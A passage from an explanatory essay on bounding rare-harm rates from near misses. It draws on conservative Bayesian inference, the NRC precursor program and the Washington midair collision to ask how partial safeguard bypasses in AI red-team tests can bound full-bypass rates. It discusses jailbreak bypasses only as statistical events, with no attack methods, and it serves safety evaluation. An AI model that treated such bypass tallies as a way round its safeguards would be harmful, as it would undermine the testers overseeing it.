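A test of ordinary size can measure the rate of an event that happens once in a hundred attempts, but it gives almost no information about one that happens once in ten thousand. Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. When the harm is rare, the ceiling on a clean run is low, which is why 520 clean prompts barely distinguished a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000.

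Kaur argues that reworking the result afterwards can't raise the ceiling. She relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which states that a quantity calculated from a record can't carry more information about the world than the record did. If a company has stored only "full bypass" or "no full bypass" for each attempt, converting those labels into a safety score out of a hundred adds no information.

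A more sensitive scoring rule, by contrast, changes which event the testers count. When borderline answers count too, the event may be frequent enough for a feasible test to bound its probability. Kaur describes greater sensitivity as the only way to move a category of harm into the range where clean results are informative. The theorem still holds, because the partial answers were already in the transcripts and the cruder rule didn't count them.

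Suppose full bypasses happen at a rate of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. A run of 1,000 attempts without one shifts the odds between the two rates by a factor of only 1.05. If partial bypasses happen at a rate of either 1% or 0.5%, the same number of attempts without a partial bypass shifts the odds between those two rates by a factor of about 150.

Even a record that contains partial bypasses can be reassuring about the more frequent event. Ten of them in 1,000 attempts favor a rate of 1% over a rate of 2% by about 23 to 1. Kaur makes the same point about a single harmful output in 520 prompts. If we compare a harm rate above about 0.27% with a rate half as high, the single output is evidence for the lower rate, because we would expect more than one harmful output at the higher rate.

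All of this evidence is about the rate of partial bypasses, but the analyst wants to know about full ones. Kaur borrows a condition from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a convenient proxy (a surrogate endpoint) instead of the outcome patients care about. The proxy supports a claim about that outcome only if it predicts the outcome in the relevant population.

The first requirement for an upper limit is that every full bypass also counts as having reached the partial stage. Then *p* can't exceed *q*, so an upper limit on *q* is also an upper limit on *p*. Some definitions meet this requirement automatically. For example, a method that gets all eight of the restaurant chain's recipes has also got three of them, and an answer with full detail has at least half the detail.

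Other definitions of a partial bypass don't count every full bypass. Suppose the chain counts a partial bypass whenever its output filter blocks a reply that contains a recipe. A method that gets all eight recipes without setting off the filter is a full bypass, but it never appears in that count. A year without a blocked reply would then put no limit on full bypasses.

A small gap of this kind is enough to undo the benefit of the grades. If some full bypasses might skip the partial stage in the record of ten partial bypasses, with *r* at most 0.1, the route through the partial stage has a limit of 0.0017. The only evidence about the other route is that it produced no full bypass in 1,000 attempts, so its limit is 0.003. The sum is 0.0047, which is higher than the 0.003 limit the analyst would get for both routes together by ignoring the grades.

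Nesting alone is also not enough to reduce the upper limit on *p*. With no full bypasses on record, the upper limit on *q* is 3/*n* if there are no partial bypasses either, and higher if there are some. The analyst needs a limit on *r* as well.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

The safest way to handle doubtful priors may be to consider all the reasonable ones and keep the most pessimistic answer. Researchers who assess safety-critical software have developed this idea since 2011 as conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the procedure. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some target. Many priors fit these beliefs, so the assessor updates each one on the test record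 and reports the least favorable result.

When no test has failed, the worst prior has a simple form. It places the good systems exactly at the target and the bad ones just beyond the limit that the assessor hopes to claim. Write *c* for the prior confidence that *p* is at most a target *t*, and *b* for the limit to be claimed. After *n* clean trials, the odds that *p* is at most *b* are at least

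*c*/(1 − *c*) × [(1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*)]^*n*.

Suppose an analyst starts with 90% confidence that the probability of a full bypass is at most 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 attempts with no full bypass, the formula supports 95% confidence in a limit of 0.00085, far below the usual 0.003. With only 50% prior confidence, the limit is 0.0030. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly found that, with no fatal accidents on record, conservative inference could support high confidence in a self-driving car after substantially fewer test miles than a classical analysis requires. These gains come from the prior confidence, so they are only as reliable as the evidence for it.

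The worst prior also depends on the statistical model. The formula assumes independent trials, but red-team attempts often aren't independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives limits for assessors who doubt that assumption. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example with such doubts in which confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then falls back toward zero. Clustered failures leave long stretches without any failures, so a very long clean run may only mean that the conditions were easy.

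The 2026 paper also examines records that leave out detail about failures. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that decides whether to intervene, and so can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Whether the record distinguishes the two kinds matters only after a failure has occurred. If the record doesn't show which kind the first failure was, the assessor can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further clean decisions. If it does show the kind, and the assessor has set no limit on how rare each kind can be, no amount of clean operation is enough.

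This happens because the stated beliefs permit a prior under which good monitors never fail in the way this one just did. Even when Salako and Muhammad assumed that each kind of failure had a probability of at least 10^−15, one failure after about 9 × 10^11 clean decisions meant that roughly 10^13 more clean decisions were needed, a thousand times as many as they calculated from the cruder record. Leaving out a detail had made a cautious method dangerously optimistic. If an assessor can't recover the detail, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possibility and keeping the lowest confidence. An analyst who isn't sure whether a record holds ten real partial bypasses or 48 could do the same.

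Their model counts both kinds of failure toward the probability that it bounds, and they list near misses and graded severity among the things it omits. But the argument carries over to partial bypasses. The same analyst has 90% confidence that *p* is at most 1 in 10,000 and has said nothing about partial bypasses. Under one permitted prior, safeguards that good never fail even in part, so a single partial bypass proves that the safeguard is not one of them, and the analyst's confidence drops to zero. Under another, good safeguards fail in part on nearly every attempt, so a record with no partial bypasses would be just as damning.

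Both priors are implausible, but the analyst can exclude them only by specifying how often a good safeguard is partially bypassed. Suppose the evidence supports a rate of 0.5–2% of attempts. With ten partial bypasses in 1,000 attempts, the worst prior in that range gives a limit on *p* of 0.0040, compared with 0.00085 when the analyst ignores the grades. If the evidence narrows the range to 0.8–1.2%, the limit falls to 0.0011.

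Even that is higher than 0.00085, and narrowing the range further won't bring it below that figure. The analyst has so far assumed nothing about bad safeguards, so the worst prior can still be one in which they also fail partially on exactly 1% of attempts. The ten partial bypasses would lower the limit only if the analyst had evidence that safeguards with a high probability of a full bypass usually have a different rate of partial bypasses.

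## How does nuclear safety turn near misses into accident frequencies?

Nuclear regulators have much of the evidence that the analyst in the last example lacked. Engineers know how a reactor's pumps, valves and generators are arranged, and they can estimate how often each one fails. When part of a plant's protection breaks down, they can therefore calculate how likely the rest was to fail too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which estimates the probability of core damage, an accident in which overheating damages the reactor's fuel.

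For each precursor, the NRC calculates a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage given what had already failed. This corresponds to the completion probability, except that each event gets its own value.

### From an event report to a probability

Operators of US nuclear plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how staff process these reports. Idaho National Laboratory, a government contractor, first compares each report with a list of criteria, such as the loss of a safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications. About 85% of the reports meet none of the criteria and are not analyzed further. An NRC analyst reviews the rest, often using a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions. If an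 event looks minor even under those assumptions, the analyst stops there.

For the remaining events, the analyst changes a computer model of the plant to match what happened and recalculates the chance of core damage. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or found another way to cool the reactor. A second analyst and a manager check the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that the NRC intends to call a precursor.

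The plant model relies on event trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event (a disturbance that the safety systems have to handle) and splits at each system according to whether that system works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

In an invented example, a plant loses power from the grid. Either of two diesel generators can replace it. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, and if the pump fails too, the crew may restore power before the fuel overheats. Each generator has a 2% chance of failing, the pump 5% and the crew 20%. If all the equipment was in working order when the grid failed, the chance of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 4 in a million. If one generator was already out for maintenance, the chance is 2 in 10,000. If the other generator then fails to start, it is 1 in 100. The NRC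 would assign the event that 1 in 100 probability even if the pump worked and the core was undamaged.

Equipment can also break without any initiating event. The NRC then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If the invented plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, a generator fault lasting 30 days adds about 0.5 in a million to that probability, and one lasting 90 days adds about 1.5 in a million.

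A fault of this second kind is a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage, so the generator would count after 90 days but not after 30. The threshold for an initiating event can be higher, according to NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. It is either 1 in a million or the plant's own probability of core damage after a permanent loss of the feedwater supply and the condenser, two normal means of removing heat, whichever is greater. For both kinds of event, an "important" precursor has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at least 1 in 1,000.

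In 2024 plants filed 165 reports. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), 24 passed the first screening and nine were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported in this way. The higher threshold for initiating events excluded a transformer fire at the Waterford plant. The fire had a conditional probability of 6 in a million, and Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas counted even though its conditional probability was lower, at 4 in a million. The number of precursors therefore does not quite equal the number of events above a fixed level of risk.

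### Adding up the precursors

To estimate an accident frequency, an analyst can add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the operating time. Suppose that 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) produced no core damage and three precursors, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The estimate is

(0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001) / 500 ≈ 0.0000022,

or 2.2 in a million per reactor-year. The zero-failure bound for the same record is 3/500, or 0.006, which is about 2,700 times as high.

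This comparison overstates the benefit of using precursors, because 2.2 in a million is an estimate and 0.006 is an upper limit. A fair comparison needs an upper limit that uses the precursors. Three events in 500 reactor-years give a 95% upper limit of 0.0155 precursors per reactor-year. If the plant model is right that no precursor has more than a 0.001 chance of leading to core damage, and if every accident has to pass through such a precursor, the upper limit on core damage is about 16 in a million per reactor-year, which is still nearly 400 times lower than 0.006.

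This gain comes entirely from the plant model. Without it, the three precursors would raise the limit from 0.006 to 0.0098. Ten partial bypasses had a similar effect when nothing outside the record limited the completion probability. The 0.001 figure comes from separate evidence about how often pumps, generators and crews fail. If that evidence makes the conditional probabilities ten times too low, the estimated accident frequency will be ten times too low too.

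The most serious precursors make up most of the sum. In the example, the largest of the three contributes 90% of the total. Two of the 74 precursors that NRC counted from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. When we observe two events, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. Even if the plant models are perfect, a decade of data from the whole US industry leaves the largest part of the sum very uncertain.

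### From Davis-Besse to the first industry-wide estimate

In September 1977 a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a feedwater valve. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. The core was not damaged. Eighteen months later, unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, a relief valve again stuck open, and the core was badly damaged.

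NRC assigns the 1977 event a conditional probability of 0.001, a figure it could only calculate in hindsight because the precursor program did not exist at the time. A review committee urged NRC in 1978 to analyze precursors as they appeared, and work began in June 1979, less than three months after the accident.

The accident that followed can't show that 0.001 was too low, because the value refers to one plant on one day and the accident happened at a different plant with a different crew. A better reason for doubt is the way risk models treated operators. In a memo reviewing the program, *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, Minogue (1983) noted that the models could readily predict the type of accident that occurred at Three Mile Island but did not handle operators' mistaken actions well. If the crew's response decides whether a stuck valve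 leads to core damage, the conditional probability is no more reliable than the model's treatment of the crew.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) made the first industry-wide estimate in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. Adding up the precursors' conditional probabilities of severe core damage gave a frequency between 0.0017 and 0.0045 per reactor-year. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that would mean an accident every two to six years.

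Three Mile Island, which entered the sum with a probability of 1, accounted for about half of the estimate. Two other events also had high probabilities. At Browns Ferry in 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. At Rancho Seco in 1978, a power failure in the instruments hid a loss of cooling water from the operators. The NRC now lists these events at 0.4 and 0.3. On those figures, the other 166 precursors together contributed about 15% of the total.

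The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the study within months and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. Dividing by 30 gives a range of about 0.00006 to 0.00015. According to Minogue, the reviewers objected that the event trees did not reflect the plants' actual equipment, that the study should have given operators more credit for improvising, and that some of the chosen failures were irrelevant. They also assumed that repairs made after the accidents would work.

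Minarick and Kukielka had warned about several of these problems in their report. They used simplified event trees and average failure rates for most plants, and relied on engineering judgment about repairs. William Cottrell, who directed the center that produced the report, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high, a range that easily includes the industry's figure.

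After the reviews, the contractors lowered their estimate only slightly, to between 0.0013 and 0.0035. Risk models of individual plants, which did not start from precursors, gave an average of about 0.0003. Minogue considered the two results compatible once he excluded the three largest events and allowed for uncertainty.

US power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident, which puts the zero-failure bound for that period below 0.00075 per reactor-year. The 1982 estimate was therefore too high for this later period. But the industry's figure is well below 0.00075, so the record can't confirm it. The record also can't show that the 1982 estimate was wrong about the 1970s, because plants changed their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island.

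Minogue considered the frequency of core damage the program's least reliable result, because it comes at the end of the event tree and each step along the tree adds more extrapolation. He had more confidence in the ranking of events. An analyst can be wrong by a factor of ten about every conditional probability and still correctly identify which 50 of 19,400 reports deserve attention.

Davis-Besse had another serious precursor in 2002, this time without an initiating event. The plant had cracked nozzles and a degraded reactor vessel head, and separate problems might have clogged the emergency sump and damaged the pumps that recirculate cooling water. NRC estimated that the combined faults had raised the probability of core damage by 0.006, which adds as much to the sum as 6,000 events at the threshold of 1 in a million. NRC had to analyze the faults together because a leak in the vessel would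 have made the sump and pumps necessary.

### Counting the same accident path more than once

Even with a perfect plant model, adding up every conditional probability overestimates the accident frequency. In a hypothetical plant, an initiating event happens once in ten years and leads to core damage only if two backup systems both fail. Each fails 1% of the time, independently of the other. The true accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10 per million reactor-years. The table gives the average result of adding up conditional probabilities over a very long record.

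| What happened after the initiating event | Conditional probability | Contribution per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Both backups worked | 0.0001 | about 10 |
| One backup failed | 0.01 | about 20 |
| Both backups failed | 1 | 10 |
| Total | | about 40 |

The total is four times the true frequency because the analyst has counted the same accident path at every stage. With three backups, it would be about eight times the true frequency. The NRC's threshold for initiating events is meant to leave out events where both backups worked. Leaving them out lowers the total to 30, which is still too high.

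The analyst can avoid this bias by choosing one stage in advance. For example, the analyst could count every initiating event in which the first backup failed, whatever the second one did, and multiply by the second one's 1% failure rate. This gives the correct 10 per million on average. Counting all initiating events instead would make the frequency easier to measure, since they happen every ten years, but the analyst would then need the model for both backups. Failures of the first backup during an initiating event happen only once in 1,000 reactor-years, so their frequency is harder to measure, but the analyst needs the model only for the second backup.

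The two-stage model of partial and full bypasses has the same problem. If the completion probability is 0.1, a tester who counts each partial bypass as 0.1 and each full bypass as 1 will, on average, get nearly twice the true rate of full bypasses. Counting every attempt that reaches the partial stage as 0.1, including those that become full bypasses, removes the bias.

Another kind of double counting arises when analysts also use the precursors to estimate the failure rates in the model. Minarick and Kukielka did this, and Minogue pointed out that their failure rate for one important system, auxiliary feedwater, came from only eight events. Suppose core damage requires two identical pumps to fail. Each failure of one pump is a precursor, and the analyst uses the number of such failures to estimate how often the other pump would fail. The estimated accident frequency is then proportional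 to the square of that number. If bad luck produces 12 failures instead of the expected eight, the estimate is 2.25 times as high, whereas it would be 1.5 times as high if the failure rate came from separate data.

Squaring the count makes the estimate too high on average, because a count above the expected number raises the estimate more than a count equally far below lowers it. If failures occur independently, the estimate is on average one-eighth too high when the expected number of failures is eight, and twice as high as it should be when the expected number is one.

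The obvious remedy is to take failure rates from other data. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their rates were within a factor of ten of those in an earlier risk study, which suggests that reusing the data had not badly distorted the individual rates. But errors of that size can multiply along an event tree. The data may still overlap today, because Idaho National Laboratory's review of event reports supports both the precursor program and NRC's studies of initiating events and system failures.

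Analysts have devised several other ways to use precursors. *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (2017), a review of the methods, lists Bier's 1993 paper on statistical methods for precursor data and a feasibility study for the chemical industry by Cooke, Goossens and colleagues. Bier and Yi (1995) compared several estimators by simulation in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true accident frequency and so can measure each estimator's error directly, which is impossible with a handful of real accidents.

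An analyst can also start with the model's estimate and update it on the number of accidents. Apostolakis and Mosleh wrote about combining expert opinion and statistical evidence about core melts as early as 1979. Suppose the analyst starts with the risk models' average of 0.0003 per reactor-year and gives it the same weight as one accident in 3,333 reactor-years. After 500 more reactor-years without an accident, the estimate is one in 3,833, or 0.00026. This method doesn't count any accident path twice, but the estimate still depends almost entirely on the model.

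### When failures are not independent

Precursors can share a cause. In 2024 one faulty diesel generator at Susquehanna put both of the plant's reactors at risk, so the NRC recorded two precursors. Both belong in the sum, since each reactor faced a higher chance of core damage. But an analyst who treats the year's ten precursors as ten independent events will calculate too narrow a confidence interval.

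Precursors may also cluster at particular plants. Seven of the significant precursors on the NRC's list happened at Davis-Besse between 1977 and 2002. Minarick and Kukielka found no apparent differences between plant types or manufacturers, but their data could not rule out differences between individual plants. If such differences exist, an industry average will be too low for some plants and too high for others.

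Dependence between failures at the same plant matters more, because it affects the conditional probabilities. In June 1973, all three auxiliary feedwater pumps at Turkey Point 4 failed to start automatically because nobody had installed the fuses in their starting circuits. The operators started them by hand. If each pump fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, all three should fail together once in a million attempts. But if one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables all three, the true figure is about one in 1,000, and an event tree that ignores shared causes would underestimate it by a factor of 1,000.

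Minogue believed that failures of this kind, along with subtle interactions that risk models could not yet represent, caused many of the significant differences between predictions. Precursors can reveal both the failures and the interactions. At Turkey Point, one missed step in construction or maintenance was enough to make the three pumps fail together, and the report of that event gave engineers a reason to look for the same weakness elsewhere. The NRC still uses precursors to improve how its plant models handle shared causes.

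Separate faults can also overlap by chance. NRC gives the example of a generator that fails its monthly test and is found to have been unable to work since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance on five of those days, the analyst must calculate the risk from having no working generator on those five days. But plants do not usually have to report the failure of a single unit when a system has several, so NRC can miss some overlaps. A missed overlap makes the estimated conditional probability too low, which counteracts the upward bias from counting a path several times.

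These problems are less serious for trends. If a method makes the estimate three times too high every year, the ratio between one year and the next is still correct. The NRC now publishes trends in the number of precursors and an annual index of their total risk. The index did not change significantly over the decade to 2024. But a trend can't provide an upper limit on the frequency of accidents, and a similar limit is needed to bound the probability of full bypasses using partial ones.

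### Does a corrected fault still count?

Plants repair the faults that precursors reveal, so the same event may be much less likely to happen again. Minogue assumed the repairs had worked when he excluded Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. When the NRC later asked operators to review precursors from 1982 and 1983, it acknowledged that changes since then might have made some events far less likely or impossible.

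A corrected fault should count in full toward an estimate of the average accident frequency in the 1970s, because the plants ran with the fault. It should count for less in an estimate of next year's frequency if there is evidence that the repair works. For instance, if tests show that a repair removes 90% of the risk from a precursor with a conditional probability of 0.001, it is reasonable to count 0.0001.

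Giving a repaired fault zero weight is harder to defend. Plants try to fix every serious fault, so an analyst who discards each one after its repair will always have a nearly clean record, however often new faults appear. A repaired fault is still evidence that the plant's designers and inspectors can overlook something of that kind. For example, operators have been repairing diesel generators for decades, yet NRC counted 16 precursors involving generator failures from 2022 to 2024, matching the highest count for any three-year period in the program's history.

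The operating time also has to cover the same period as the events. In 1982, the industry's reviewers counted reactor-years up to that year but left out the precursors from the most recent years. This lowers the estimated accident frequency whether or not the plants have become safer, because it adds operating time without the events that occurred in it.

A consistent calculation would use only the data from after the repair. Suppose that, in the earlier record of 500 reactor-years, the precursor with a probability of 0.001 happened at the end of the first 100 and led to a repair across the industry. Counting that one event over all 500 reactor-years gives an upper limit of about 9.5 in a million on accidents of this type. The 400 reactor-years after the repair had no such precursor, which gives a limit of 3/400 × 0.001, or 7.5 in a million, only about a fifth lower. To lower the limit much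 further, the analyst needs direct evidence about the repair, such as tests of the new equipment.

The industry as a whole seemed to improve after Three Mile Island. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* found lower rates for most initiating events and system failures in 1980 and 1981 than in the previous decade, though not all of the decreases were statistically significant. Minogue cited a preliminary core-damage frequency of about 0.00025 for those two years but warned against relying on it because only eight precursors from the period had a probability above 0.001.

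### Combining data from many plants

Hierarchical Bayesian methods offer a compromise between treating all plants as identical and analyzing each one alone. They assume that each plant has its own failure rate and that these rates vary around an industry average. They use data from all the plants to estimate how much the rates vary, then move each plant's estimate toward the average, with the largest adjustments for plants with little data.

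In oil drilling, for example, a kick is an unplanned flow of oil, gas or water into a well that can cause a blowout if the crew does not control it. Suppose that data from many rigs suggest an average of two kicks per 100 wells, and that rates vary enough between rigs that this average should count only as much as 100 wells of data from a single rig. If one rig has had three kicks in 50 wells, its own rate is 6%, but the combined estimate is (2 + 3)/(100 + 50), or 3.3%.

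*Probabilistic risk assessment of major accidents* (Khakzad, Khakzad and Khan, 2014) applies this approach to blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico. It combines an event tree with records of kicks, leaks and failed blowout preventers from various rigs to produce a starting distribution for each failure probability. An analyst can then update these distributions with data from a particular rig.

*Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* compared a hierarchical method with a conventional Bayesian one in a case study of Deepwater Horizon. The hierarchical estimate responded more strongly to changes in the precursor data, and the method could represent differences between sources. The researchers counted both as advantages. But a strong response to precursors improves the estimate only if the event tree's conditional probabilities are right, which a single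 disaster can't establish.

Combining data also requires the plants or rigs to be similar enough that data from one can improve the estimate for another. Rigs with the same kind of blowout preventer are probably similar enough. If the group includes equipment that fails in a different way, the group average can move the estimate for a particular rig further from the true value.

### What would a safeguard tester use instead of a plant model?

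A tester who wants to treat partial bypasses as the NRC treats precursors needs the conditional probability of a full bypass given each one. In the restaurant example, an attacker who has obtained three of the eight recipes and one whose single recipe was stopped by the output filter have different obstacles left, so they should not get the same probability just because both are partial bypasses.

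To calculate these probabilities, the tester would need a map of nearly all the important routes to a full bypass and, for each route, the rate at which the remaining safeguards fail against attacks that have already defeated the others. A filter's failure rate on ordinary attacks is not enough, for the same reason that one pump's failure rate could not predict what happened at Turkey Point. This evidence has to come from separate tests.

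Safeguards pose a further difficulty because attackers, unlike broken generators, act deliberately. Someone who has obtained three recipes can study what worked and try again. The NRC needs to know how many days a generator was out of action to calculate the added risk. A safeguard tester would similarly have to specify how many more attempts the attacker gets.

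## What do aviation and spaceflight show about reading near misses?

Aviation authorities record far more near misses than nuclear regulators do, but they seldom have a model, like those used for nuclear plants, to convert each one into a probability of an accident. Like readers of red-team reports, they mostly have counts and descriptions.

The midair collision near Washington in January 2025 is a good test of how much we can learn from such counts. An Army helicopter following the Potomac River south at night hit a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), calls it the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. Pilots, controllers and radar systems had been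 recording close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport for years.

### Reports and radar tracks

Near-miss data come from people's reports and from recorded aircraft positions. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers can file voluntary reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, generally does not punish them for honest mistakes they report. Controllers must also report certain events, such as suspected cases of aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow. The table shows how often each source recorded a close call between an airplane and a helicopter near the airport, according to the NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

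| Source | Period | Close calls per year |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 8.2 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 2.1 |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 |
| Radar, aircraft within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | 2018–2025 | 67 |

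Radar found 67 encounters a year on two routes alone, while no reporting system averaged more than 18 a year for the whole area. The comparison is rough because the periods and definitions differ.

The Army's count of zero is the most misleading figure in the table. Military helicopters made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the accident. Yet the Army's system had no near-miss reports from the area, so an analyst with only the Army's data would have seen no near misses.

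Some crews could not have reported an encounter because they never knew about it. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress an example in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). An airliner's collision-avoidance system may warn its pilots about a helicopter that has no such system, and the helicopter crew may never find out. Other pilots probably saw the airliner, kept clear of it and considered the encounter routine.

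The number of reports is the number of close encounters multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose an airport has 60 close encounters one year and 40 the next, while a publicity campaign raises the share reported from 20% to 40%. Reports rise from 12 to 16 even though the airport has become safer. Similarly, a company that doubles its bounty for jailbreaks could receive more reports of partial bypasses even if fewer occur.

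Radar records close passes whether or not anyone is willing to report them, but it measures only distance. Near Washington, controllers often let a pilot who reported seeing another aircraft take responsibility for staying clear of it, a practice called visual separation. Two aircraft could then pass close together with both the pilot and the controller considering it normal. The radar counts include these encounters and don't separate them from those in which nobody was looking.

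The investigators gave inconsistent accounts of where the count of 15,214 close encounters came from. FlightGlobal (2025) quoted Homendy in March 2025 as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report attributes the count to radar. If the encounters had been reported voluntarily, people would have raised the alarm about 390 times a month, whereas most of the encounters on radar may have worried no one. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that the first and later estimates conflicted and that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter.

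People also have to classify the encounters that automated systems detect. An automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during that period. According to Homendy, the reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. An encounter can be dangerous even if no one breaks a rule, so the count of zero didn't show that the encounters were safe. A grader that checks only whether a model refused makes a similar mistake.

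### Does the number of near misses predict the number of accidents?

Herbert Heinrich, a safety engineer at an insurance company, proposed the best-known ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He claimed that of every 330 workplace accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. If that ratio held everywhere, a factory could estimate its risk of major injuries by counting minor ones, and could halve major injuries by halving minor ones. The equivalent in the two-stage model of partial and full bypasses would be knowing that the completion probability is always 1 in 330.

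Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, reviewed the claim in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Heinrich's original records were no longer available, and his description of the ratio had changed between editions of his book. Manuele also pointed out that serious injuries had fallen more slowly than minor ones, whereas a fixed ratio would mean both fell at the same rate.

A single ratio also fails when some hazards are more likely to kill than others. Suppose a factory has 900 slips and 100 electrical faults in a decade. Each slip has a 1 in 9,000 chance of killing someone and each fault a 1 in 100 chance, so we would expect 0.1 deaths from slips and one from faults. A manager who eliminated every slip would remove 90% of the near misses but only about 9% of the expected deaths. The NRC avoids this problem by giving each precursor its own conditional core damage probability.

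In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested whether airlines with more minor events are more dangerous. They measured danger as a passenger's chance of being killed on a randomly chosen flight. For each major US airline, they compared this risk with the rate of nonfatal events per 100,000 departures between January 1990 and March 1996.

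| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Every correlation is negative, so airlines with more nonfatal events tended to have lower death risks. Counting only the more serious events made the correlation more negative, even though one might expect those events to be better predictors. Barnett and Wang concluded that nonfatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety, but that safety staff should still learn from them.

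This evidence is weaker than it looks because fatal accidents were rare. Passengers died in only 15 accidents on the large established airlines from 1987 to 1996. Barnett and Wang could not rule out that all these airlines were equally safe, in which case nothing could have predicted which would have the most deaths.

Suppose instead that ten airlines average 1.5 fatal accidents each over a decade and that their true risks typically differ from the average by 30%. Luck would then affect the accident counts so much that even a perfect measure of true risk would have an expected correlation with them of only about 0.34. With so few airlines, the correlation would be negative about one time in six. The negative correlations could therefore have arisen even if incidents were informative, but they do show that nobody had grounds for using incident rates to rank airlines by the risk of passenger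 deaths.

The comparison over time is harder to explain as luck. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on major US domestic airlines doubled while passengers' risk of death fell to a third. Risk of death per reported event therefore fell to a sixth. More complete reporting and safer aircraft may each account for some of that change. Whatever the cause, an analyst who applied the old ratio to the new reports would have estimated a risk six times too high.

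Another test is whether accidents and incidents have the same causes. Nazeri, Barbara and colleagues (2008), in *Contrast-Set Mining of Aircraft Accidents and Incidents*, compared the contributing factors in each and found some that were significantly associated with accidents. If only luck separated an accident from an incident, each factor should be about equally common in both. Reducing incidents that lack the factors associated with accidents may therefore do little to prevent accidents.

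### What could the Washington counts have predicted?

From October 2021 to December 2024, commercial airplanes made 944,179 takeoffs and landings at the airport. The NTSB counted 15,214 cases in which an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, or about one for every 11,100 takeoffs and landings, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. In another subset of 210, they were less than 600 feet apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. A Heinrich-style ratio for the airport could therefore have used 15,214, 210 or 85 near misses to the one collision that followed.

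Consider an analyst at the end of December 2024, a month before the accident. No airliner had collided with a helicopter in those 944,179 takeoffs and landings, so the zero-failure bound was about 1 in 315,000. At the airport's level of traffic, this limit would allow a collision every 13 months. (A longer record would have given a lower limit, provided that routes and traffic had not changed much.)

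None of the 85 very close encounters ended in a collision, which puts a 95% upper limit of 3.5% on the probability that such an encounter does. Multiplying this by the upper limit on how often the encounters happen gives an upper limit of one collision every 11 months, slightly higher than the limit calculated without the encounters. As with the ten partial bypasses, the analyst needed outside evidence about how likely a near miss is to become the full event.

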